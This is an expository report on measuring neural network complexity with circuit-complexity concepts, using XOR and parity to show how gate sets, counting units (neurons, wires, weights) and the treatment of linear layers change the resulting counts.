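# Measuring neural network complexity with circuit-complexity concepts

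## Circuits, neural networks and what a complexity measure can be about

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how hard a function is by how many simple operations it takes to compute and how they are arranged. These operations are gates, such as AND and OR, and a circuit is a diagram of gates joined by wires. A neural network has a similar structure, with many small units that each do a little arithmetic on the outputs of others. So we can ask how much computation a network contains, as complexity theorists do for functions. The answer depends on several choices, starting with what exactly to measure.

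### Boolean circuits

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. *Boolean Function Complexity* (Jukna, 2012) defines a circuit as a list of such functions. The list begins with the n input variables, and every later entry applies a gate from a fixed set to earlier entries. The circuit therefore has no loops, and any entry can feed any number of later gates. A gate's fan-in is its number of inputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, not counting the input variables, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

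Take XOR, the function that returns 1 when its two bits differ. One circuit for it is

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y).

The circuit has four gates: an OR, an AND, a NOT and a final AND. Its depth is three because the longest path runs through x AND y, then the NOT, then the final AND. Other conventions give different numbers for the same circuit. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, count every node, including inputs, so the size is six. The textbook *Models of Computation* leaves NOT gates out of the depth, so the depth is two. Both conventions are valid, but readers can't interpret a reported size or depth without knowing which convention was used.

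The circuit complexity of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it, or the depth of the shallowest, over a stated gate set. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) lists three common gate sets: AND, OR and NOT; all two-input gates except XOR and its negation; and all two-input gates. The choice of gate set affects the complexity of even tiny functions. For parity, which is the XOR of n bits, Jukna gives the exact minimum as 4n − 4 gates over AND, OR and NOT, 7n − 7 over AND and NOT alone, and 3(n − 1) if NOT gates aren't counted. For two bits, that makes four, seven and three gates, or one if the gate set includes XOR.

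A four-gate circuit for XOR can be written in one line, but proving that it is the smallest means ruling out every smaller circuit. For XOR, the proof is short enough to give here, and is a small case of an argument by Schnorr that Jukna presents. We treat NOT gates as free and suppose, for contradiction, that two gates, each an AND or an OR, are enough.

- The earlier gate, g, takes x and y, possibly negated. Some value of x fixes the output of g whatever y is (if g is x AND y, then x = 0 does it).
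- XOR still depends on y once x is fixed, so y must also run directly to the other gate. By the same reasoning, so must x.
- That gate has only two inputs, so g goes unused. But a single AND or OR returns 1 on one or three of the four bit pairs, and XOR returns 1 on two.

XOR needs at least three AND or OR gates in total. It also needs a NOT gate, because the output of a circuit with only AND and OR gates never drops from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0 to 1, and XOR's output does so whenever the other input is 1. The minimum is therefore four gates, counting NOT gates.

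### Why most functions need large circuits

A small circuit can compute XOR, but most functions need large circuits. Claude Shannon proved this in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) without examining any particular function, by comparing the number of circuits of a given size with the number of functions. The version below follows Rao's *Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments* (2021), with logarithms to base 2.

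A function of n bits returns 0 or 1 on each of 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Each gate in a circuit of size s has one of three types and two inputs, each with at most s possible sources, which gives at most 3s² choices per gate. Allowing a little extra for inputs and constants, there are at most (4s²)^s circuits, which is less than 2^(3s log s). If s = 2^n/(3n), then log s is less than n, so 3s log s is less than 2^n. There are therefore fewer circuits of that size than functions, so at least one function has no such circuit.

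In fact, nearly all functions lack such a circuit. By Rao's count, at most one function in 2^(2^(n−2)) has a circuit of the slightly smaller size 2^n/(4n). For n = 20, that size is about 13,000, and at most one function in 2^262,144 has a circuit that small.

The bound is also nearly tight, because no function needs many more gates than this. A simple circuit uses a chain of ANDs to test for each input on which the function returns 1, then joins the tests with ORs. This takes on the order of n·2^n gates. Splitting the function on its last bit, then splitting each half again, and so on, reduces the number to order 2^n. Lupanov's method saves another factor of n by stopping the splitting when about log n bits are left, building every possible function of those bits once, and sharing the results, which gives a circuit of order 2^n/n gates.

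The counting argument does not identify a specific function that needs exponentially large circuits. For decades the best lower bounds for specific functions were small multiples of n. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a bound of 3.1n over all two-input gates, and a recent preprint's improvement to 3.5n. Weis gave the first bound that grows faster than n in 2026. Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) rederives it and extends it to encodings of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. The large gap between bounds just above linear and exponential ones bears directly on neural networks, because a trained network computes one specific function, and the counting argument does not show how large a circuit any specific function needs.

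### A ReLU network as a circuit

A feedforward ReLU network computes in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds a constant (its bias), and applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Written with matrices, layer k computes

h_k = ReLU(W_k h_(k−1) + b_k),

where h_0 is the input. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b until the outputs fit a set of examples. The ReLU is essential, because a stack of purely linear layers always reduces to a single one, as 1cademy's *Solution to the XOR Problem* (2021) points out.

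XOR is the standard demonstration of this. No straight line separates the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), as Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, explains, and the exercise sheet *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* shows what happens if one tries anyway: linear regression returns 0.5 for all four pairs. Two ReLU neurons are enough to repair this. The network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

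is the running example of this report. Here it is on the four bit pairs, beside the four-gate circuit.

| x, y | ReLU(x+y) | ReLU(x+y−1) | f(x, y) | x OR y | x AND y | Circuit output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two computations are related but not the same. On bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals x AND y. The other neuron differs from OR because it returns the number of ones, which is 2 in the last row, so the network has to subtract the AND twice. The circuit uses four gates (three if NOT is free), while the network uses two neurons and a weighted sum.

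For many purposes, a neural network can be read as a circuit, with neurons as gates and non-zero weights as wires. Both are loop-free diagrams in which simple units pass results forward. Circuit theory has also long covered both. *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* (Franco, 2001) describes a field whose circuits range from AND and OR gates to networks of threshold or sigmoid units. However, circuits and neural networks differ in four ways that this reading obscures.

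Wires in a neural network carry real numbers, whereas those in a Boolean circuit carry only bits. The example XOR network therefore also has outputs at points where XOR is undefined, such as 1 at (0.5, 0.5) and −2 at (2, 2). Fan-in also differs. A neuron can add a thousand inputs in one step, but a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 999 gates for its output to depend on a thousand bits.

A Boolean gate comes from a short fixed list, but each neuron has its own weights, so the "gate set" of a network is infinite and training picks the gates from it. Shannon's argument relied on there being three types of gate, so it does not apply unchanged to networks. If each weight is stored with a fixed number of digits, the number of networks becomes finite again and some version of his count works. Trained networks are also seldom exact. Where the circuit returns 1, the network may return 0.97,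 so a rule such as rounding is needed to decide whether the two are equal.

### Function, network, and computation on data

A complexity measure for a neural network can describe any of three things. It can describe the function the network computes, by the size of the smallest circuit or network that computes it. It can describe the network itself, by its size. Or it can describe the computation the network carries out on a particular dataset, by what its neurons do on those inputs. People easily mix these up, which causes much of the confusion about complexity measures.

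An oversized network for XOR makes the difference visible:

g(x, y) = ½·ReLU(x+y) + ½·ReLU(x+y) − 2·ReLU(x+y−1) + ReLU(x+y−3) − ReLU(x+y−4).

The first two terms of g are half-strength copies of the same neuron, and the last two neurons return zero unless x + y exceeds 3, which cannot happen when x and y are bits. So g agrees with f on all four input pairs. We can now count neurons for each of the three purposes.

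The network has five hidden neurons, but XOR needs only two. One is not enough, because the output of a network with a single hidden neuron can only rise, or only fall, as the neuron's weighted sum grows. To compute XOR, that sum would have to be larger at both (0,1) and (1,0) than at (0,0) and (1,1), or smaller at both. Neither is possible, because the sums at (0,1) and (1,0) always add up to the same total as the sums at (0,0) and (1,1).

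The computation on data gives a third number. Across all four input pairs, three neurons in g return a nonzero value at least once. Removing (1,1) from the dataset lowers this count to two, although the network is unchanged. A stricter count includes only neurons that cut a negative number to zero on one pair and let a positive number through on another. On all four pairs, this count is one. Only ReLU(x+y−1) qualifies, since x + y is never negative on bits.

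A function's complexity depends on its domain. On the four bit pairs, f and g are the same function, but they differ on the plane, where f(2, 2) = −2 and g(2, 2) = −1. A smaller domain can also reduce the number of gates needed. If only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) matter, for example, a single OR gate computes XOR. Complexity theorists studied the size of this reduction early on, for instance in *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975). Jukna states the eventual result that if a function of n bits has to be right on only N inputs, about N/log N gates suffice, plus a number proportional to n. For a million labelled examples, something like 50,000 gates plus the linear term would therefore suffice, whatever the labels, though the formula is asymptotic and the figure is only a guide. This ceiling applies to any circuit complexity ascribed to a network from its training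 examples alone.

In Boolean circuit theory, a large circuit can also need only a few gates to compute its answer on a typical input. Jukna describes circuits, due to Chashkin, that may stop as soon as the answer is certain. Any circuit that decides whether at least two of n bits are 1 has at least n − 1 gates. But one can examine the bits three at a time, spend six gates on each triple, and stop at any triple that contains two ones. The computation stops after six gates on half of all inputs and after twelve on half of the rest, so the average is around twelve gates however large n becomes.

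Finding a function's smallest circuit is very hard, which is a problem for most work at the level of the function. Franco avoids the search by computing a score from the truth table. The score is the share of input pairs differing in one bit for which the function's outputs also differ. AND scores 0.5 and XOR scores 1. Franco trained small networks on all 65,536 functions of four bits, and the score tracked their accuracy on inputs held out of training. Average accuracy fell from 0.88 for functions scoring between 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.35 for those between 0.8 and 0.9. The score is useful, but it does not measure circuit size. Parity has the highest possible score for every number of inputs n, yet 4n − 4 gates compute it. A random function scores about 0.5 but almost certainly needs around 2^n/n gates, so the two measures rank these functions in opposite orders.

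### One network or a family of functions

Many results in complexity theory have the form "parity needs a number of gates proportional to n", where parity is an infinite sequence of functions, one for each input length. Under the convention Jukna states, a sequence f requires on the order of φ(n) gates if, for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many n, no circuit with fewer than c·φ(n) gates computes the n-bit member of f. Such a result therefore gives no lower bound for any particular n.

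A trained network has one input length. Its function has a definite circuit complexity, and that is a number and not a rate of growth. To bring an asymptotic theorem to bear, one has to say which family the network belongs to, and there may be several candidates or none. The running example does extend naturally. With s for the sum of n bits,

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s−1) + 2·ReLU(s−2) − 2·ReLU(s−3) + …,

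continued to n terms, computes parity, and for n = 2 it is f again. It uses n neurons, each of which reads all n inputs, so the wires grow in number like n² while the neurons grow like n. At n = 2 nobody could have seen that.

The circuits in a family for different input lengths need not be related. Arora and Barak give the example of a yes-or-no question about n that no algorithm can answer for every n. A family of tiny circuits can answer it, because the circuit for length n has the right answer built in. Similarly, networks trained separately at different input sizes may each be small without sharing a common method.

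### Four properties to ask for

Before choosing a measure it helps to know what one would like from it. Four wishes come up repeatedly.

1. Rewriting the network should not change the value. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply everything that enters a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and the outputs stay the same. One can also split a neuron into two half-strength copies, as in g. A measure of the function should ignore all of these. For a measure of the network as it stands, one might want to ignore the reordering and the rescaling but register the split, so the wish has to specify which rewritings it covers.

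2. The measure should behave well under composition. Feeding the output of one network into another gives one way of computing the combined function, so one expects the value for the combination to be no more than the sum of the two values.

3. Someone should be able to compute it. Given the weights, and a dataset if the measure calls for one, there should be a procedure that ends in reasonable time and gives the same number to anyone who repeats it. A guaranteed upper or lower bound may do instead, provided everyone knows which of the two it is.

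4. It should be sensitive to what the network has learned. Take two networks with identical layouts, one with random weights and one after training. Whatever the trained network has learned lies in the difference between their weights, and a measure meant to describe learning has to respond to that difference.

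## Choose the gates, and whether to count neurons, wires or weights

Counting operations requires a gate set, which is a list of the operations that count as one step. Every other operation has to be built from those, so the choice of gate set can determine the result before anyone looks at a network. The choice between counting neurons, wires or weights matters just as much, and changing the unit can reverse which of two networks ranks as more complex.

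### What each gate set makes cheap

With two-input AND, OR and NOT gates, logic takes few gates and arithmetic takes many. Schoolbook multiplication of two 32-bit numbers takes several thousand gates, so a Boolean count of a trained network mostly reflects its number format. The advantage of this gate set over the others is that every bit of every weight has to appear somewhere in the circuit, so nobody can lower the count by packing work into very precise numbers.

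A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One gate can compute an AND, an OR or a majority vote over any number of bits, so a weighted addition followed by one comparison counts as a single gate. Theorists adopted threshold circuits as a model of neural networks, and now use constant-depth ones to describe transformers. Threshold gates are bad at passing on numbers. Each outputs a single bit, so passing on a whole-number sum between 0 and 100 takes at least seven gates.

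A ReLU neuron can send that number down one wire. Computing a maximum also takes only one ReLU, since max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). Multiplying two inputs is harder. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and the graph of xy is curved, so the network can only approximate the product, and needs more layers for more accuracy.

A sigmoid neuron applies σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because σ is curved, four such neurons can multiply. For small x and y,

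σ(t + x + y) − σ(t + x) − σ(t + y) + σ(t) ≈ σ″(t)·xy,

where σ″(t) is the second derivative at a point t of our choosing, a constant that one divides out at the end. With t = 1, x = 0.1 and y = 0.2 this gives 0.0208, against a true product of 0.02. Shrinking the inputs beforehand improves the match, but it costs precision. Even in this example, four numbers near 0.75 cancel to leave about −0.002.

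Arithmetic gates work on real numbers directly. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) use four nested gate sets. The smallest has constants, addition and multiplication. The next adds maximum and absolute value, the third adds powers and roots, and the largest adds reciprocals. They also worked out how large a network each gate needs when the activation function has some curvature, as the sigmoid does. Addition and multiplication need a fixed number of neurons at any accuracy. A reciprocal needs a number of parameters that grows like log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and a maximum needs slightly more. A ReLU network, by contrast, can compute a maximum exactly but must be larger to multiply more accurately.

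Even an if-statement has no fixed price. One informal tally over addition, multiplication and ReLU, whose author calls the calculations sloppy, arrives at 20 operations for a reciprocal (five rounds of Newton's method at four operations each), 21 for a division and 32 for "if p then x, else y". Most of those 32 go on a reciprocal that sets the slope of a steep ramp. With the slope stored as a constant, the price falls to 12. And if p is a bit and x and y lie between 0 and M, two ReLU neurons do the job exactly:

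ReLU(x − M(1 − p)) + ReLU(y − Mp).

### XOR under each gate set

The running example shows how much these conventions matter even for two bits. As a threshold circuit, XOR takes two gates,

h = [x + y ≥ 2], output = [x + y − 2h ≥ 1],

where the brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if not. The gate h is x AND y, and the output gate subtracts it twice, just as the ReLU network does. A single threshold gate cannot compute XOR, because no straight line separates the two classes. With arithmetic gates, (x − y)² is enough.

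| Way of computing XOR | Gates or hidden neurons | Wires | Non-zero weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 7 | none |
| Threshold gates, output also reads x and y | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Threshold gates in strict layers (OR, AND, then output) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| ReLU network f | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| ReLU network, output also reads x and y | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Oversized ReLU network g | 5 | 15 | 18 |
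| Subtraction and multiplication | 2 | 4 | none |

The neuron counts in the ReLU rows exclude the final sum, which would add one to each. The counts in the threshold rows include the output gate, because it applies a threshold. A count of 2 in a ReLU row is therefore not equivalent to a count of 2 in a threshold row.

Allowing wires that skip a layer also changes the neuron count. When x and y are bits, ReLU(x + y) equals x + y, so a network whose inputs connect directly to the output doesn't need that neuron. It can compute XOR with one neuron, as x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). The proof that one neuron is too few applies only to networks without such wires.

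### What neurons, wires and weights each measure

Neurons are the easiest to count, but a neuron with two inputs and a neuron with ten thousand both count as one. The number of wires reflects the amount of arithmetic more closely, since each wire stands for one multiplication and roughly one addition.

Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, though. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million wires both before and after training, so the raw wire count fails the requirement that a measure should respond to learning. The count reflects learning only after someone deletes the small weights and checks that the network still works. The result then depends on the cut-off for "small" and on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

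A network that reuses weights has more wires than weights. A 3 × 3 filter that slides over a 28 × 28 image has nine weights, but it applies them at 676 positions, which makes 6,084 wires. The weight count measures how much training had to determine, while the wire count measures how much computation the filter does.

### Parity: few neurons or few wires

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) shows how much these counts can differ for sigmoid networks that compute Boolean functions. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the definition needs a rule for reading the output. A network computes a function with separation ε if, for some cut-off θ, the output is at most θ wherever the function is 0 and more than θ + ε wherever it is 1. The separation is noticeable if ε shrinks no faster than 1/n^k for some fixed k as the number of inputs n grows. The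 weights are polynomially bounded if none exceeds some fixed power of n. The paper calls a circuit with both properties robust.

The threshold circuit for XOR shows why both conditions matter. Replace its gates by sigmoids with steepness K:

h = σ(K(x + y − 1.5)), output = σ(K(x + y − 2h − 0.5)).

With K = 10, the output is at least 0.99 where XOR is 1 and at most 0.01 where it is 0. With K = 3, these bounds are 0.6 and 0.4. With K = 1, the circuit returns 0.44 on (0,1) and 0.56 on (1,1), so no cut-off separates the two classes correctly. All three versions have two gates and five wires.

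A robust sigmoid circuit of depth 3 can compute the parity of n bits with O(n) wires, meaning at most a constant times n. Depth here counts layers of neurons, including the output. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a short construction.

1. One neuron reads all n bits and outputs σ(m/n).
2. In the middle layer, n neurons each read only that output. Neuron k compares it with a value halfway between σ((k−1)/n) and σ(k/n) in its input, and multiplies the difference by a large weight, so that it returns nearly 1 if m ≥ k and nearly 0 otherwise.
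3. The output neuron adds these results with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The total is close to 1 if m is odd and close to 0 if m is even.

Each of the three layers has n wires, for a total of 3n. Neighbouring values of σ(m/n) are at least 1/(6n) apart, and a weight of order n log n widens that gap enough to bring each middle neuron within 1/(10n) of 0 or 1. Even if all n errors add up, the total is off by at most 1/10. For n = 100, the circuit has 300 wires and its largest weight is about 8,300. Changing the signs can produce any other function that depends only on the number of ones.

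A depth-2 circuit has no layer for a neuron that collects the sum, so its neurons must take the inputs directly. About n² wires are enough to compute parity this way, and at least about n²/log²n are necessary. The lower bound holds because a robust depth-2 circuit with E wires yields a ratio of two polynomials whose sign matches parity on every input. This ratio has degree at most about √E·log n, and any ratio that matches parity in this way has degree at least n/2.

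Threshold circuits cannot use the depth-3 trick, because a collecting gate would pass on one bit instead of the sum. At any constant depth, they need a superlinear number of wires to compute parity, at least n^(1+α) for some α > 0 that depends on the depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* reports that its authors at first believed sigmoid circuits had a similar limit and had sketched a proof. When they asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 to formalize the sketch, it found the linear-wire circuit that refutes the claim.

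The same regrouping works for ReLU. In the parity network that extends f, we can add one neuron that computes the sum and feed only its output to the other neurons. For n = 100, this raises the number of neurons from 100 to 101 and cuts the number of wires from 10,100 to 300. The original network is simpler if we count neurons, but more than thirty times as complex if we count wires.

The ranking of gate sets can also depend on whether we count gates or wires. A result from the 1990s shows that, with polynomially bounded weights, threshold and sigmoid circuits of depth d both need roughly n^(1/(d−1)) gates for parity. The two are therefore about equally efficient at parity by gate count, but sigmoid circuits need fewer wires. Minimizing one count can also greatly increase the other. At depth 3, parity needs only about √n gates, but the circuit with 3n wires uses n + 2.

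### Harder functions, and the price of precision

The saving on parity depends on the answer being a function of a single sum, and other functions can require large circuits. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a polynomial-time computable function for which robust depth-3 sigmoid circuits need n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires, up to logarithmic factors. The function splits half of its input into blocks and takes the parity of each block. The other half of the input selects which function of those parities to return.

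The proof fixes all but one randomly chosen bit in each block. Most neurons in the bottom layer then behave almost like simple polynomials. The proof merges these into a single polynomial, leaving few of the original neurons. With the weights rounded to a grid, there are too few such small circuits to match all the functions that the input can select. This is Shannon's counting argument again, applied to the simplified circuits. Kane and Williams proved bounds of the same size for threshold circuits in 2016, but their proof relied on threshold gates often becoming constant when most of their inputs are fixed, which sigmoids do not do.

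Sigmoid networks can need fewer gates than threshold or ReLU networks once their weights are unrestricted. One example is the inner product modulo 2, which takes two strings of n bits and returns the parity of x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. Computing it takes at least on the order of n gates in threshold circuits and n/log n in ReLU networks. According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, sigmoid circuits need only O(√(n log n)) if their depth may grow with n. The circuit packs blocks of bits into large integers so that one stretch of digits in the product of two integers gives the inner product of their blocks. Four sigmoid neurons approximate each product, the circuit adds the products together, and a chain of neurons extracts the sum's binary digits one at a time.

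For n = 10,000, the construction uses 1,852 gates and has depth 393. But it packs bits into integers of up to about 392 binary digits, and the multiplication step works only if the network resolves differences far below 2^(−1000). Standard 32-bit numbers carry 24 significant binary digits. The result does separate the gate sets, but it is irrelevant to any network that runs on ordinary hardware, which the gate count alone doesn't show.

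### Translating a count from one gate set to another

A complexity count for threshold gates carries over almost unchanged to sigmoids. As with XOR above, each sigmoid can be made steep enough to imitate a threshold. The depth and number of gates stay the same, and the weights grow only by a modest factor.

Translating a sigmoid circuit into a threshold circuit can make it much larger. The threshold circuit approximates each sigmoid with a step function, using one gate per step, and the steps have to be fine enough that errors do not build up through later layers. For a sigmoid circuit with s gates, depth d, weights up to W and separation ε, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a translation of size about (Ws)^d/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 gates, depth 3, weights up to 10 and separation 0.1, that is ten billion gates. This is only an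 upper bound, and a particular circuit may need far fewer. Still, it explains why complexity theorists can call the two models equivalent "up to polynomial factors" even though a lower bound of n^1.5 gates in one does not carry over to the other.

The size of the weights affects every such translation. A gate without weights can imitate a weight of 5 by taking five parallel wires from the same source, so a small integer weight can be replaced by that many wires. Large weights would need too many wires for this to be practical. For a threshold gate on n bits, integer weights up to 2^(O(n log n)) always suffice, and some functions need weights of that order, so a single wire can carry a weight with more digits than the gate has inputs.

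Separation can matter as much as weight size. Robust depth-2 sigmoid circuits have the same power, up to polynomial factors, as two layers of majority gates. If the separation may be zero, depth-2 sigmoid circuits with small weights can simulate circuits whose top gate is a threshold gate with unrestricted weights. For some functions, circuits with such a top gate are exponentially smaller than two layers of majority gates.

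### Compiling a circuit into a network

Kratsios and colleagues give a general procedure for translating arithmetic circuits into neural networks. For each kind of gate, they build a small network that imitates it to any required accuracy. They then rearrange the circuit into layers, replace every gate with its imitation, and pad the shorter paths so that values arrive together. If the circuit approximates a function within ε, the resulting network approximates it within 2ε.

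The overhead depends on the gate set. For circuits of constants, additions and multiplications with at most k inputs per gate, the network is deeper than the circuit by a factor of order log k. Its number of non-zero parameters is at most of order kΔ(W + E), where Δ is the circuit's depth, W its width and E its number of wires. Adding maximum gates brings a term k^Δ into the bound, which is about a million for two-input gates and a depth of 20. Repeated multiplication can make values and their errors very large, so the imitated gates have to be extremely accurate. Kratsios and colleagues describe these bounds as worst cases, and the overhead can be much smaller for a circuit whose values stay small.

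For example, a circuit of additions and minimums can find the shortest distance between two points in a graph of v points. Compiling this circuit gives a neural network with about v⁴·log(1/ε) parameters, up to smaller logarithmic factors. A bound based only on the function's smoothness grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to v². Knowing an algorithm can therefore make the estimate much smaller. The estimate is still an upper bound on what the function requires. A network trained on shortest paths may work in another way, and training may never find the compiled solution.

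Kratsios and colleagues call their measure real gate complexity, and say it omits the number of bits, the precision of the parameters, memory traffic, training time and conditioning, which is how strongly small errors in the inputs affect the result. The inner-product circuit shows what these omissions can hide, since a number with a thousand digits counts the same as the number 1.

### What to state alongside a count

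A reader needs the following details to interpret or reproduce a count. They can be brief, as the entries for the network f show.

- **The gate set.** Say which operations cost one step, how many inputs each may take, and what is free, such as constants, negation or linear maps. For f: ReLU neurons with any number of inputs, and a free output sum.
- **The unit.** Say whether the number refers to neurons, wires or distinct weights, whether it includes biases, and which cut-off turns a small weight into zero. For f: two hidden neurons, six wires, and seven non-zero weights and biases, with no cut-off.
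- **The layout.** Give the depth, and say whether wires may skip layers. For f: one hidden layer and no skipping.
- **Weight size and number format.** Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its weights but not the outputs, so fix a scale before quoting the largest weight. For f: incoming weights of 1, a largest outgoing weight of 2 in absolute value, and small integers throughout.
- **The inputs and the standard of correctness.** Name the domain, and say whether the output has to be exact, fall on the correct side of a cut-off with some separation, or lie within an error tolerance. For f: exact on the four bit pairs.
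- **The status of the number.** Say whether it is a proven minimum, a lower bound, or the size of a circuit that somebody found. If it comes from another gate set, give the overhead of the translation. For f: two neurons is the minimum for this layout, and six wires is an upper bound.

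## Decide what a linear layer costs

The XOR network f ends in a weighted sum, which the neuron counts left out. Including it would add one to the count. In a large trained network, however, most of the arithmetic is multiplication by fixed matrices, so the linear layers can add nothing to the count or make up nearly all of it, depending on the counting rule.

### The case for charging nothing

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, argue that a linear map should add nothing to a network's complexity. They reason that if a single gate can always replace a chain of gates of the same kind, as is true of linear maps, the number of gates in the chain is not a meaningful measure of complexity.

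Biases do not change this. For two layers,

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a matrix times x plus a constant vector. A stack of L layers equals the single layer Wx + b with

W = W_L W_(L−1) ⋯ W₁,
b = b_L + W_L b_(L−1) + W_L W_(L−1) b_(L−2) + … + W_L ⋯ W₂ b₁.

Each bias is multiplied by every matrix that comes after it. For example, three layers in a row that each compute 2x + 1 equal one layer that computes 8x + 7.

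Janik and Witaszczyk then apply the same reasoning to a ReLU neuron. The neuron acts as a linear function on some inputs and returns zero on the rest. Because both behaviours are trivial under composition, Janik and Witaszczyk attribute all of the neuron's complexity to switching between the two, which they measure with switching entropy.

In a ReLU network without skip connections, consecutive linear layers merge into one, but not across a ReLU, so a network with k hidden layers reduces to at most k + 1 linear maps. Counting one unit for each map would add a number that the ReLU layers already determine.

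Linear maps are also easy to identify from their outputs. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, point out that the outputs on a basis determine a linear map, which is not true of nonlinear maps. If a linear layer takes 1,000 numbers as input, 1,001 test inputs are enough to recover all its weights and biases: the zero vector, and the 1,000 vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

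### Where the argument fails

The composition argument holds if any linear map, however large, counts as one gate. But gates of unlimited size make almost any computation trivial. A chain of functions from n bits to n bits is itself such a function, so if every such function counted as one gate, the whole chain would need only one gate.

Circuit complexity avoids this collapse by limiting each gate to a few inputs. In a linear circuit, each gate computes a weighted sum of two values, which can be inputs to the circuit or outputs of earlier gates. Two gates in a row can combine three inputs, which a single gate can't do. The chain therefore no longer collapses into one gate, and the number of gates is meaningful again.

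The discrete Fourier transform shows how much this matters. It turns D samples into D weighted sums, one for each frequency:

X_k = x₀ + w^k x₁ + w^(2k) x₂ + … + w^((D−1)k) x_(D−1), where w = e^(−2πi/D).

For D = 4, computing each sum separately takes three gates per output, or 12 in total. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) needs eight gates in two stages. The first stage computes

s₀ = x₀ + x₂, s₁ = x₀ − x₂, s₂ = x₁ + x₃, s₃ = x₁ − x₃,

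and the second computes

X₀ = s₀ + s₂, X₁ = s₁ − i·s₃, X₂ = s₀ − s₂, X₃ = s₁ + i·s₃.

For D = 1,024, the fast Fourier transform has ten stages. Each stage groups the values into 512 pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with a + cb and a − cb, for some constant c. This takes one multiplication per pair, or 5,120 complex multiplications in total, which agrees with the formula ½·D·log₂D in *Mathematical foundation of symmetric fast Fourier transform* (2026). Applying the same transform as a single dense matrix with 1,024² entries takes about a million multiplications, roughly 205 times as many.

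Written as a neural network, the fast version is a stack of ten sparse linear layers with two non-zero weights per row, for a total of 20,480 non-zero weights. Multiplying the ten matrices into one leaves the function unchanged but loses the fast algorithm.

A linear circuit of depth d corresponds to a product of d sparse matrices, with one wire for each non-zero entry. Not every matrix has a factorisation of this kind with few non-zero entries. In *Lower Bounds for Matrix Factorization*, Kumar and Volk construct n × n matrices for which any product of d factors has at least n^(1+1/(2d)) non-zero entries. For n = 1,024 and two factors, this lower bound is about 5,800, far below the roughly one million entries of the full matrix.

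Dense layers can also need fewer multiplications before they are collapsed. For example, a linear layer from 1,000 numbers to 10, followed by one from 10 back to 1,000, takes 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 multiplications. The collapsed matrix has a million entries, so it takes a million multiplications. If the middle layer is wide instead, as in 10→1000→10, collapsing reduces the number of multiplications from 20,000 to 100.

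Quantum circuits are another counterexample, and an awkward one, because circuit complexity in quantum physics motivated Janik and Witaszczyk. The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n complex numbers, and each gate multiplies that list by a matrix. Before measurement, a whole quantum circuit is therefore one linear map. If all linear maps had zero complexity, all quantum circuits would too. Physicists still count the gates, because each acts on only one or two qubits. The standard Fourier transform circuit for ten qubits, whose state has 1,024 entries, uses 55 such gates plus a few swaps. It cannot replace the FFT, because a measurement returns one random outcome rather than the 1,024 numbers.

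### How many operations a matrix needs

Suppose we define a linear layer's complexity as the smallest number of gates in a linear circuit that computes it. For almost every real n × n matrix, that number is at least n²/2, because a linear circuit with s gates has only 2s adjustable constants, while the matrix has n² independent entries.

*A Note on Natural-Proofs for Super-Linear Lower Bounds for Linear Functions* (Raz, 2026) studies the question over finite fields, such as single bits with XOR as addition. A counting argument like Shannon's applies there, and Raz states that most linear maps need on the order of n²/log n gates. For n = 1,024, most bit matrices need more than about 26,000 gates. Adding gates that multiply two inputs together never makes an arithmetic circuit for a linear map smaller.

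Specific matrices are much harder to analyse. In July 2026, Raz still called it a fundamental open problem to prove that some explicit linear map needs more than order n gates. He also showed that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, a broad class of proofs cannot establish any bound higher than n times a power of log n.

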